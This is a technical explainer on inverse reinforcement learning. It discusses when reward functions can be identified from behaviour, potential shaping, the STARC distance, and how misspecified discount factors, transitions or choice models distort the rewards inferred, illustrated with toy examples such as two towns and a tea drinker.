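Skalse and colleagues propose judging whether ambiguity matters by what an observer wants to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy in a particular environment. If all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that use.

The entropy-regularized model works well for ranking policies in an unchanged environment. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that every reward function that fits gives the same difference in value between any two policies. In all three columns of the table, for example, if the traveller is in A with the border open, the value of going to B and staying there is 2.77 higher than the value of staying in A.

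This is because each month the formula adds the $v$ of the town she is in and subtracts half the $v$ of the town she goes to. The next month it adds the $v$ of that new town, which discounting halves, so the two terms cancel. Along any path, only the $v$ of the starting town remains, and it is the same for every plan that starts there.

Van der Laan and colleagues also consider a platform that removes an item from its menu. They show that all the reward functions that fit the original behaviour predict the same new behaviour, provided that the remaining choices lead to the same outcomes as before.

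With the border closed, the terms no longer cancel, because the formula for setting off from A still subtracts half of $v(B)$ but the traveller starts the next month in A. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that comparisons under new transitions, or under a new discount factor, generally need further assumptions. Even with the border open, it is ambiguous whether she is better off finding herself in A or in B, which is a comparison of $v(A)$ with $v(B)$. She has never had to choose between these situations, because each month she starts in one town or the other.

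Skalse and colleagues sort the ambiguity into several kinds. The best known is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. When the discounted rewards are summed over a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

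This seems to contradict the example, since Cao and colleagues' formula is shaping with $\Phi = -v$. But when the environment changes, a reward that depends only on the state and the action still has the old destinations built into it, so the traveller receives the loan for going to B even when she never gets there. If the reward depends on where she arrives, the loan adjusts, and all three columns predict that she would set off from A 80% of the time after the closure. They still differ on which town it would be better to be locked in, because shaping changes the value of the starting state.

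Making the reward depend on where the agent arrives creates a new difficulty, which Skalse and colleagues call redistribution over next states. Suppose a taxi driver goes to the airport, where she gets a long fare half the time and a short one the other half. Her choices show how much the trip is worth to her on average, but not how much each outcome is worth. Rewards of 10 for a long fare and 0 for a short one fit her behaviour, and so do 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. If the share of long fares rises to 90%, the trip is worth 9, 5 or 1 under these three rewards. Redistribution also leaves the reward for impossible events unconstrained. While the border was open, the traveller never set off from A and ended up in A, so her behaviour puts no limit on how much she would like or dislike being turned back.

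Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can make prediction in a new environment impossible. For any set of expected rewards assigned to the actions whose consequences differ between the old and new environments, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. Skalse and Abate point out that earlier analyses by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues missed this kind of ambiguity because they assumed that rewards depend only on the state, or only on the state and the action.

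Scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best. If a person is entropy-regularized, doubling both her rewards and $\lambda$ leaves her behaviour the same, so an observer who does not know $\lambda$ cannot tell strong wants from steady choices. Researchers commonly set $\lambda$ to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units. This choice starts to matter when someone weighs her rewards against something measured in other units, such as money.

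Optimal behaviour leaves more ambiguity than any of these. Someone who always drinks tea may like coffee second best and water least, or the other way round. Both rankings make tea the best choice, so the ambiguity is harmful only when the tea runs out.

### Watching her under other conditions

Adding a different kind of data from the same environment often helps little, because most sources of data leave similar kinds of ambiguity, according to Skalse and colleagues. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a proposal in which a person and a machine act together so that the person can actively clear up the machine's uncertainty about the reward, but notes that the ambiguity remains if they share only one environment.

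A change of environment is more informative. The closed border, which makes the three reward functions disagree, can also show which of them is right. When she is locked in A, the logarithm of her odds of setting off is

$$\log 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v(A) - v(B)).$$

If she sets off 92% of the time, $v(A)$ exceeds $v(B)$ by 2. The observer now knows all four rewards except for an added constant.

A different discount factor would fit the behaviour equally well. Someone with the same rewards who cared only about the current month would behave exactly like the traveller behind the closed border, because in both cases the choice doesn't affect a future she cares about.

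Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two entropy-regularized people who are assumed to share a reward function but have different discount factors or live in sufficiently different environments. The formula expresses the rewards in terms of the first person's policy and an unknown $v$, and again in terms of the second person's policy and an unknown $\tilde v$. Setting the two expressions equal gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. "Sufficiently different" means that these equations leave only an added constant undetermined. Then either the reward function is identifiable up to that constant, or no single reward function fits both people.

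The second possibility makes the assumptions partly testable. If the traveller sets off 92% of the time when locked in A, the formula predicts that she would set off only 8% of the time when locked in B. If she sets off at a different rate, either the observer's model is wrong or her rewards changed. Her rewards might well have changed, because she may not enjoy the journey once she knows that guards will turn her back.

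It is also hard to find two people who differ in patience but not in what they want. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest watching one person while her environment changes, again assuming her rewards stay the same. The method also requires knowing the discount factors. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, because inferring it from choices would require more assumptions or other sources of information.

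Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues replace it with a quick computer calculation. They put the coefficients of the equations in a matrix and show that the rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations, is $2n - 1$. All 100 pairs of random environments they generated, with 18 states and five actions, passed this test. So did a pair of 100-square grids in which moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other. Passing guarantees an answer when the policies are known exactly, but if the two environments are nearly identical, small errors in the policies can still make the answer wrong.

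A deadline can replace a second environment. Suppose the traveller's stay lasts exactly two months and nothing afterwards counts. Her choices in the last month show, for each town, how much more she likes setting off than staying. Her choices in the first month also depend on what the last month will be worth in each place, so the observer can find the missing difference by comparing the two months. The observer has to watch many such stays to estimate her choice probabilities for each month.

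In 2021, Kim and colleagues gave conditions on the graph of possible moves under which this works, and Cao and colleagues restate and extend them. If the outcome of every move is certain, this works if the person can remain in her starting state, she can reach every other state within $d$ steps, and the deadline is at least $d + 1$ steps away. For the two towns, $d$ is 1, so two months are enough. If she can't remain in the starting state, two round trips whose lengths have no common factor are enough, with a longer deadline.

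All of these methods assume that the person errs in the way the model describes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) instead studies a person who never errs, and lets the observer choose the environments. Suppose there are three towns, and the person likes B best and C least. The observer can offer her a choice between A for certain and a lottery that sends her to B with probability $p$ and otherwise to C. By adjusting $p$ until her choice switches, the observer finds where A's reward lies between those of B and C. Rewards that depend only on the state are then identifiable up to a constant and a scale factor.

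### Wants that no choice reveals

Some preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many environments the observer tries. A farmer may love sunshine or be indifferent to it, but she can't control the weather, so adding any amount to her reward for sunny days changes none of her decisions. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever people's actions don't affect part of the state, the reward function is not identifiable, even up to a constant, from any number of people in any number of environments. Economic models often include such variables, such as stock prices and customer demand.

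Some preferences about time also can't be inferred from behaviour. A commuter may prefer mornings to evenings, but nothing she does will bring the next morning sooner. Cao and colleagues show that when states follow a strict cycle like this, such a preference can't be inferred even from behaviour under a deadline.

Predicting behaviour may not require identifying the true reward function. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid in which wind pushes the traveller around, observing experts who each faced a different pattern of wind. After four experts, further ones revealed nothing more about the rewards, which were still not identifiable. Even so, the reward function the researchers recovered gave the right policy under a new wind pattern. They also prove, more generally, that every reward function that fits the observed experts gives optimal behaviour in a new environment if and only if watching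 an expert there would reveal nothing further about the rewards.

The farmer's decisions are likewise predictable without knowing how she feels about the sun. But her feelings about it matter to anyone who wants to know how well her life is going, or who could give her something she was never able to choose.

The remaining option is to restrict the reward function itself. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls independently of its decisions. They found a rank of 552 where 799 was necessary. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. With this restriction, the data determined all three weights exactly, with no free constant. The result depends on the list being complete, because the reward function has no weight for anything else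 the firm's managers care about.

The common-sense reading of the two towns is a restriction of the same type. It assumes that she cares only about which town she is in, not about the travelling, so each town has a single reward. The two equations for A then give $v(B) - v(A) = 2.77$, which means that B is worth 2.77 more per month than A. The equations for B give the same difference. If she had stayed in B only 70% of the time, they would have given 1.69, and no reward function of this kind would have fitted. At 80% one does fit, but her behaviour is equally consistent with a love of the journey out of A.

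## When small errors change the answer

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with $\lambda = 1$ values tea 0.02 more than coffee. She chooses tea 50.5% of the time. If she valued coffee 0.02 more instead, she would choose tea 49.5% of the time. An observer who records 1,000 choices and assumes she prefers the drink she chose more often will be right only about 62% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the observer needs about 27,000 choices, or about 74 years of data at one drink a day.

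Hadamard's third condition, stability, requires the solution to vary continuously with the data. In value learning, the inverse of the behavioural model must be continuous, so that a small enough change in the policy changes the inferred reward function only slightly. This matters because observers can only estimate the policy, and their model of how the person chooses is always somewhat wrong.

Whether the tea drinker's case is unstable depends on what counts as a slight change in the reward function. As her policy moves from 50.5% to 49.5% tea, the inferred difference in reward between tea and coffee moves from 0.02 to −0.02. That change is small, so the inverse is continuous in the ordinary sense. But anyone using the inferred reward to pick a drink for her would switch from tea to coffee.

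### Measuring the distance between reward functions

The ordinary distance between two reward functions is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this distance misleads. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a distant reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as before. A very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

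They propose a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". A common version has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one by potential shaping or redistribution over next states, take the one with the smallest sum of squares. This is its standard form.
2. Divide the standard form by its length, so that the new length is 1. (If the length is zero, leave it alone.)
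3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

Shaping, redistribution and scaling are exactly the changes that preserve the ranking of policies in a given environment, so the procedure removes only those differences. The distance ranges from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

For a single choice of drink, subtracting the average gives the standard form. The table compares four reward functions with the one in its top row.

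| Tea | Coffee | Water | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 |

If the top row is correct and an adviser relies on the third, the adviser will approve a switch from coffee to water. That costs the person half the difference between her best and worst drinks. Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance limits such losses in general. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy under $R_1$ and $R_2$. If $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

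$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1, R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some switch of this kind really would be costly. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

The bound expresses the loss as a fraction of what is at stake. If someone can choose only between tea and coffee, getting the preference backwards loses everything at stake, even if that is only 0.02. The bound uses a fraction because behaviour reveals rewards only in units of $\lambda$. A patient who doesn't understand two treatments may choose between them almost at random, so her choices would look like those of someone who hardly cared, even though one treatment would suit her far better.

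STARC measures how differently two reward functions rank policies, regardless of how they rank starting points. The traveller's three possible reward functions were therefore at distance 0 from one another while the border between the two towns was open, even though they differed on which town was better for her.

### Small errors in the policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use this distance to ask how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred reward function is badly wrong. Suppose the observer assumes one model, the person follows another, and the two models' policies differ by at most $\delta$ for every reward function. The assumed model is robust if, in every such case, the inferred reward function is within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

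They prove that a model is robust in this sense if and only if it sends reward functions more than $\epsilon$ apart to policies more than $\delta$ apart. To see why this is necessary, suppose the model sends two reward functions more than $\epsilon$ apart to policies within $\delta$ of each other. Suppose also that people with each of these reward functions behave as the model predicts for the other, while everyone else follows the model. Nobody departs from the model by more than $\delta$, but the observer infers the wrong reward function for both groups. If reward functions more than $\epsilon$ apart always lead to policies more than $\delta$ apart, an error of $\delta$ is too small to make the observer confuse them.

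No continuous behavioural model passes this test if the observer allows every reward function. Any reward function that expresses a preference ranks policies in the opposite order to its negative. This stays true as both shrink towards zero, so the distance between them remains 1. But because the model is continuous, the policies it predicts for the two reward functions both approach that of someone who is indifferent, as with the tea drinker.

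Replacing the Boltzmann formula with another continuous one doesn't help. Skalse and Abate prove that if a continuous model gives the same policy whenever all rewards are multiplied by a positive number, it gives the same policy for every reward function. Shrinking any reward function towards zero leaves such a model's policy unchanged, so by continuity that policy must be the one for zero reward. A useful continuous model must therefore let strength of preference affect behaviour for at least some reward functions, and it must predict nearly indifferent behaviour when preferences are faint.

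The optimal model is unaffected by scale, but it isn't continuous. It also leaves so much ambiguity that an observer can make a substantial error even when the model is correct and the observer knows the policy exactly.

Very weak preferences may be rare, but Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum ordinary length for reward functions does not exclude them, because shaping can add length without adding any preference. If tea is worth 10.01 and coffee 9.99, the reward function has a length of about 14, but the person still chooses tea only 50.5% of the time.

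### Wrong discount factors and wrong transitions

The observer also has to assume a discount factor and a set of transitions. Skalse and Abate find that any error in $\lambda$ is harmless under the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularized models, because it only rescales the rewards. But even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transitions can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 from the true one, as far apart as the first and third rows of the table of drinks.

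Their example for the discount factor has three places, which we can call home, a park and an office. A woman can walk to the office directly or through the park. To any reward function for her, we add 90 for entering the park and subtract 100 for going on from the park to the office. If her discount factor is 0.9, the loss of 100 one step later counts as 90 now and cancels the gain, so she behaves as before. If it is 0.89, the loss counts as only 89, so the park route gains 1, which could be enough to make it the better route.

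Suppose two people both have a discount factor of 0.9, but one has the original rewards and the other has the altered ones. They behave identically, so an observer who assumes 0.89 infers the same reward function for both. But at 0.89 their reward functions may rank the routes differently, so the observer must be wrong about at least one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that comparing the reward functions at 0.9 or any other discount factor doesn't avoid the problem. Their result covers every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

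A smaller error in the discount factor, however, requires larger rewards to produce the same effect. If the observer assumed 0.899 instead of 0.89, the gain would have to be 900 and the loss 1,000. A tiny error can do great damage only because the theorem allows enormous rewards that cancel. An observer can exclude such rewards by assuming that nobody is so delighted to enter a park and so upset to leave it, but this is an assumption about the person.

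For the transitions, they consider a walker on a grid whose opposite edges join up. On a slippery floor, a step to the right takes her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and other steps go astray in the same way. On a dry floor, she lands exactly where she aims. The following two reward functions behave as in their example:

| Movement | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
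| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, $R_1$ and $R_2$ both give an average reward of 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down. On the dry floor, $R_1$ favours going right and $R_2$ favours going left. Suppose someone with $R_2$ walks right on the slippery floor, but the observer believes the floor is dry. The observer will conclude that she would go right on a dry floor, when she would actually go left.

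Observers can also be wrong about which options a person had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. If a shop has run out of brown bread, a customer who prefers it will buy white. An observer who thinks both were on the shelf will infer that she prefers white, and will become more confident of this each time it happens.

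Skalse and Abate's theorems all concern the worst case, so a single pair of troublesome reward functions is enough to make a model fail. They acknowledge this and suggest testing robustness on a set of likely reward functions instead. If a model is robust on a set that contains the true reward function with 95% probability, and the learning algorithm chooses from that set, then the inferred reward function is close to the true one with at least 95% probability. The theorems don't establish how often the bad cases arise.

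### When a better model gives a better answer

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters $\theta$, and the observer chooses the $\theta$ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model.

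They also have a negative result. For any record of behaviour with continuously varying actions, and any assumed model, they construct a person who is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines which end she likes. The observer sees her pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. In fact $\theta$ is close to 0, but people with such a $\theta$ wildly overestimate the value of numbers in a tiny band around 1. The model's error is minute because the band is so narrow.

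This construction is contrived, as Hong and colleagues recognize. It puts the person's bias exactly where the observer happened to look. The observed action is "most likely" only in the sense that the probability density peaks there. The model's error stays small only if the band is so narrow that she almost never picks a number in it.

Their positive result is the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

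where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred list of parameters, $\theta^*$ the true one and $D$ the divergence averaged over the states that the person visits. It requires strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Tikhonov's formula is stable for a similar reason, but there the curvature comes from an added penalty, and here it has to come from the behaviour itself.

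With unlimited data, the misfit of any $\theta$ is a constant plus the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction for that $\theta$. At the true parameters this divergence is $D$, so their misfit exceeds the lowest misfit by at most $D$. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance $r$ from the best fit have a misfit at least $cr^2/2$ higher than the best fit does. So if the true parameters are at a distance $r$ from the best fit, $cr^2/2$ can't exceed $D$.

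Let $\theta$ be how much more the tea drinker values tea than coffee. If she chooses tea with probability $p$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when she chooses each drink equally often but only about 0.01 when she chooses tea 99% of the time, which raises the factor $2/c$ from 8 to about 200. Because the inequality bounds the squared error, halving the bound on the error in $\theta$ requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

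Hong and colleagues also prove that a small error in the discount factor or the transitions causes only a small divergence, but the constants in their upper bound can be large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 3.6. The divergence between someone who always drinks tea and a model that tosses a coin is 0.69, so the bound is too loose to be useful in this case.

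In simulations on three small grids, travellers could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1, while avoiding lava. They moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The travellers either underestimated that risk or cared too little about the future. An observer who assumed neither bias had to infer what the goal was worth. The observer's error grew gradually as the bias increased.

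In the computer game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where the pilot was trying to land. Simulated pilots that misjudged the power of their engines, or that had not finished learning to fly, gave similar results. Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing a version with simpler controls and fitted a single policy to all their play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer modelled the pilot as a mixture of this human policy and a near-optimal one, and inferred the landing place more accurately as the human share increased.

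These results are encouraging but narrow. Each experiment estimated a single number and treated the rest of the reward function as known. In the test with human players, each improvement moved the model straight towards the policy that generated the data. Real models of human behaviour may improve in some respects and stay wrong in others.

Skalse and Abate object to three of Hong and colleagues' assumptions. The first is measuring error by the ordinary distance between parameters. Hong and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the inferred rewards may be used in unforeseen environments. Some environment can always turn a small disagreement into a large loss, so Hong and colleagues could not bound performance without knowing the environment.

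Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues treat this ambiguity as a separate issue, but it is the reason a wrong discount factor causes errors in the inferred reward. The gain of 90 and loss of 100 in the park are an example of potential shaping, and if only one reward function fitted the walker's behaviour, there would be no other to confuse it with.

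Their remaining objection is that strong log-concavity is opaque and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds. The condition fails wherever ambiguity remains, because changing the parameters in a direction that doesn't affect behaviour leaves every probability the same, and strong log-concavity requires curvature in every direction. It can also fail with a single parameter. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

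The two papers' theorems are compatible because they cover different cases. Hong and colleagues' guarantee applies when the observer already knows the reward function except for a few numbers that the behaviour determines. Skalse and Abate's warnings apply when almost any reward function is possible. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), in which wrong models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. Hong and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that an observer who knows how a person is irrational can sometimes learn more from her than from someone who behaves optimally.

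### Restoring stability by restricting the reward function

In 1943, twenty years before he published his formula, Tikhonov showed that restricting the unknown can make an inverse problem stable. He relied on a theorem from topology that a continuous one-to-one map on a compact set has a continuous inverse. When a reward function is a finite list of numbers, a set of reward functions is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points.

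To see why, suppose a sequence of policies converges to a policy $\pi$, while the reward functions that produce them stay at least some fixed distance from $R$, the reward function that produces $\pi$. Because the set is bounded, some subsequence of these reward functions converges to a limit $R'$, which also belongs to the set. The map is continuous, so $R'$ produces $\pi$. But $R$ also produces $\pi$, and the map is one-to-one, so $R'$ must equal $R$. This contradicts the assumption that the reward functions stay away from $R$.

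The theorem applies to reward functions in standard form with length 1. These form the surface of a sphere, which is compact. The Boltzmann-rational policy varies continuously over the sphere, and no two points give the same policy, because shaping and redistribution are the only changes that preserve the policy. The inverse is therefore continuous. On the sphere, the STARC distance is half the ordinary distance, so for every $\epsilon$ there is a $\delta$ that makes the model robust. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its proof relies on adding shaping to reward functions with weak preferences, and the standard form removes shaping.

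For tea and coffee, the sphere has just two points, (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). With $\lambda = 1$, both points imply that the person chooses her favourite drink 80% of the time, so seven choices are enough to identify it with more than 95% reliability. But someone who chooses tea 50.5% of the time fits neither point, so in her case the restriction has replaced a failure of stability with a failure of existence. An observer who accepts the closest fit will still often pick the wrong drink, and will also wrongly conclude that she has a clear preference.

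Fixing the length means assuming that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength relative to the randomness of their choices. It implies that nobody is close to indifferent, and that anyone who cares more about one thing must care less about others. Behaviour can refute this assumption, as the tea drinker's does. Setting only a minimum and a maximum length is a weaker restriction that also makes the inverse continuous. If the tea drinker's preference is at least 0.2 in either direction, she chooses her favourite at least 55% of the time, and about 270 choices are enough instead of 27,000.

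If the observer doesn't know $\lambda$, fixing the length is only a choice of units. A reward function on the sphere can then fit the tea drinker's choices, with $\lambda$ at about 71. But this doesn't restore stability, because $\lambda$ has no upper limit, and at large values every reward function leads to nearly random choices. Fixing the length helps only when it is an assumption about the person.

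### Nearly identical environments

Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether two environments identify a person's rewards, but it assumes that the observer knows the person's policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how the test can mislead when the policies are only estimates.

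In terms of the two towns, their example gives an entropy-regularized traveller a reward of 1 for each month in B and nothing for a month in A. In one environment, she spends the next month in A with probability 75%, whatever she does. In the other, the probability is 25%, except that one of the actions available in A raises it by $\beta$. For any $\beta$ above zero, these environments pass the test. But if $\beta$ is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, the only sign that she dislikes A is that she avoids that action 50.2% of the time. If she preferred A, she would avoid it 49.8% of the time. An observer could easily infer a reward function with the opposite sign, which would perform badly in a new environment that gave her more control over where she lived.

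Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle. Each environment leaves the reward function undetermined in the directions of potential shaping. The angles between two environments' sets of directions are called principal angles. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in either environment. The second smallest is above zero exactly when the environments pass the test, and a larger angle means they pass by a wider margin.

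Two lines on a map that cross at a right angle fix a point well, even if each is slightly out of place. If the lines are nearly parallel, a small shift in one moves the crossing a long way. In the same way, if the inferred reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal to within $\hat\varepsilon$ in both environments, the loss from using it in any other environment is at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

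where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. When the angle is small, making it ten times smaller means that $\hat\varepsilon$ has to be about a hundred times smaller for the same guarantee. The number of recorded journeys that their analysis requires grows with $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$, so it rises about ten-thousandfold.

The guarantee requires a compact set of reward functions, as Tikhonov's argument does, and the stability it provides can be weak. For the entropy-regularized model, the bound contains the factor $\exp\left(2R/((1-\gamma)\lambda)\right)$, where $R$ is the largest reward allowed. With $R = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this factor is about 485 million, and it rises steeply as the person's choices become less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case figures and that better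 ones may be possible.

Experiments on a windy grid tested the role of the angle, using simulated experts who faced a north wind in one environment and an east wind in the other. Stronger winds made the environments more different and increased the second principal angle. The inferred rewards were then closer to the true ones and worked better in two new settings, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls. The angle depends only on the transitions and the discount factor, so an observer who knows these can calculate it before watching anyone and choose the environments accordingly.

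Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that when an observer has only one environment, the inferred rewards still work reasonably well in a new one if the two are similar enough that even the largest principal angle is small. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a tiny error in the transitions can be disastrous, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the loss in units of reward, not as a fraction of what is at stake, and limit how far apart two possible reward functions can be. Their bound grows with the square of that limit, so it is useful only to an observer who is willing to assume in advance how strongly the person could feel about anything.

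## How regularizers pick one reward function

"Regularization" has two meanings in value learning. An entropy bonus regularizes the policy and is part of the model of how the person chooses. A penalty or normalization regularizes the reward function, and the observer adds it to choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. The entropy bonus makes the forward map from rewards to behaviour better behaved, but a whole family of reward functions still fits, so the observer also needs a penalty or normalization to choose one.

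### What the entropy bonus repairs

With an entropy bonus, each reward function leads to exactly one policy, which varies smoothly with the rewards. Without the bonus, a tiny change in the rewards can switch the person from one action to another. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) point out in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the bonus also prevents a constant reward from explaining all behaviour. Someone with a constant reward and the bonus would choose all actions equally often, so a constant reward fits only people who do that.

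However, Jeon and colleagues prove that potential shaping still leaves the policy unchanged for a wide class of bonuses, not just the usual entropy bonus.

The choice of bonus is an assumption about the person. One alternative that Jeon and colleagues consider is a form of Tsallis entropy, which equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. With two actions, the gap in value is twice the gap in probability. If someone takes the better action 80% of the time, the implied gap in value is 1.2, compared with 1.39 under the usual entropy with $\lambda = 1$. At 99%, the gaps are 1.96 and 4.60. If she never takes the worse action, a gap of 2 is enough to explain it, while the usual entropy would require an infinite gap.

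### A question for comparing the rules

The two-town example makes the rules easy to compare. The person sets off from A 80% of the time and stays in B 80% of the time, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. If the border closes, neither action takes her out of the town she is in. How much better is it for her to be locked in B than in A?

Let $W(A)$ be the value of being locked in A, including the entropy bonus. Every month there is like the last, so $W(A)$ satisfies

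$$W(A) = \log\left(e^{R(A,\text{stay}) + W(A)/2} + e^{R(A,\text{switch}) + W(A)/2}\right),$$

which gives $W(A) = 2\log\left(e^{R(A,\text{stay})} + e^{R(A,\text{switch})}\right)$. The same holds for B. Inserting the family of rewards that fit her behaviour turns the two sums of exponentials into

$$0.2\,e^{v(A)/2} + 0.8\,e^{v(A) - v(B)/2} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,e^{v(B)/2} + 0.2\,e^{v(B) - v(A)/2}.$$

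The second is exactly $e^{v(B)-v(A)}$ times the first, so

$$W(B) - W(A) = 2\,(v(B) - v(A)).$$

Her behaviour leaves $v(B) - v(A)$ free, so the answer depends entirely on the rule. (The entropy bonus is the same in both towns, because her choices in one mirror those in the other, so it cancels.)

### The largest margin

Ng and Russell's rule is for a person who always takes the best action, and for rewards that depend only on the state. Among the reward functions that make her policy optimal, it chooses the one that maximizes

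$$\sum_s \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} \left[(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\right](s) \;-\; \alpha \sum_s |R(s)|, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max}.$$

The bracket is the left-hand side of Ng and Russell's inequality, used here as a margin. The minimum picks the best alternative. The second term is an absolute-value penalty, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states.

Suppose she always leaves A and always stays in B. In both towns her action leads to B and the alternative to A, and the margin works out as $R(B) - R(A)$. The rule therefore maximizes

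$$2\,(R(B) - R(A)) - \alpha\,(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).$$

If $\alpha$ is below 2, the answer is $R(B) = R_{\max}$ and $R(A) = -R_{\max}$. If it is above 2, both rewards are zero. Being locked in B is therefore better by $4R_{\max}$ in the first case and no better in the second. Her behaviour does not affect $R_{\max}$.

The rule addresses non-uniqueness. It excludes the constant reward whenever some other reward has a margin that outweighs its penalty, although ties can remain. It doesn't provide stability. If a slight change in her preferences reversed her choice between the towns, both rewards would jump from one bound to the other. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a linear normalization constraint to exclude trivial solutions.

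Maximizing the margin assumes that a person would lose as much as possible by acting differently. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, connect this with opportunity cost, the economists' idea that a rational agent maximizes the value of what she chooses relative to what she gives up. But a rational agent chooses the best option under the rewards she has, and that option need not be much better than the alternatives.

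### Rewards that depend only on the state

The remaining rules apply to the entropy-regularized model. If the reward depends only on the state, the formula for the rewards has to give the same number for every action. Comparing any action $a$ with a fixed action $a_0$ gives

$$\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a_0|s)} = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a] - \mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a_0]\right).$$

She therefore prefers one action to another only because of where it leads. For the two towns, this restriction gave $v(B) - v(A) = 2.77$, so being locked in B is better than being locked in A by 5.55.

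Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward exists if and only if these equations have a solution. This condition is demanding because there are usually far more equations than unknowns. They also describe when the solution is unique up to a constant. Two states are linked if she could reach either of them from the same state. If every action has only one possible outcome, the reward is unique exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The reward is therefore unique in the towns example, because she can reach both towns from A. It is not unique in the example of a commuter's mornings and evenings, because the commuter can never choose between them.

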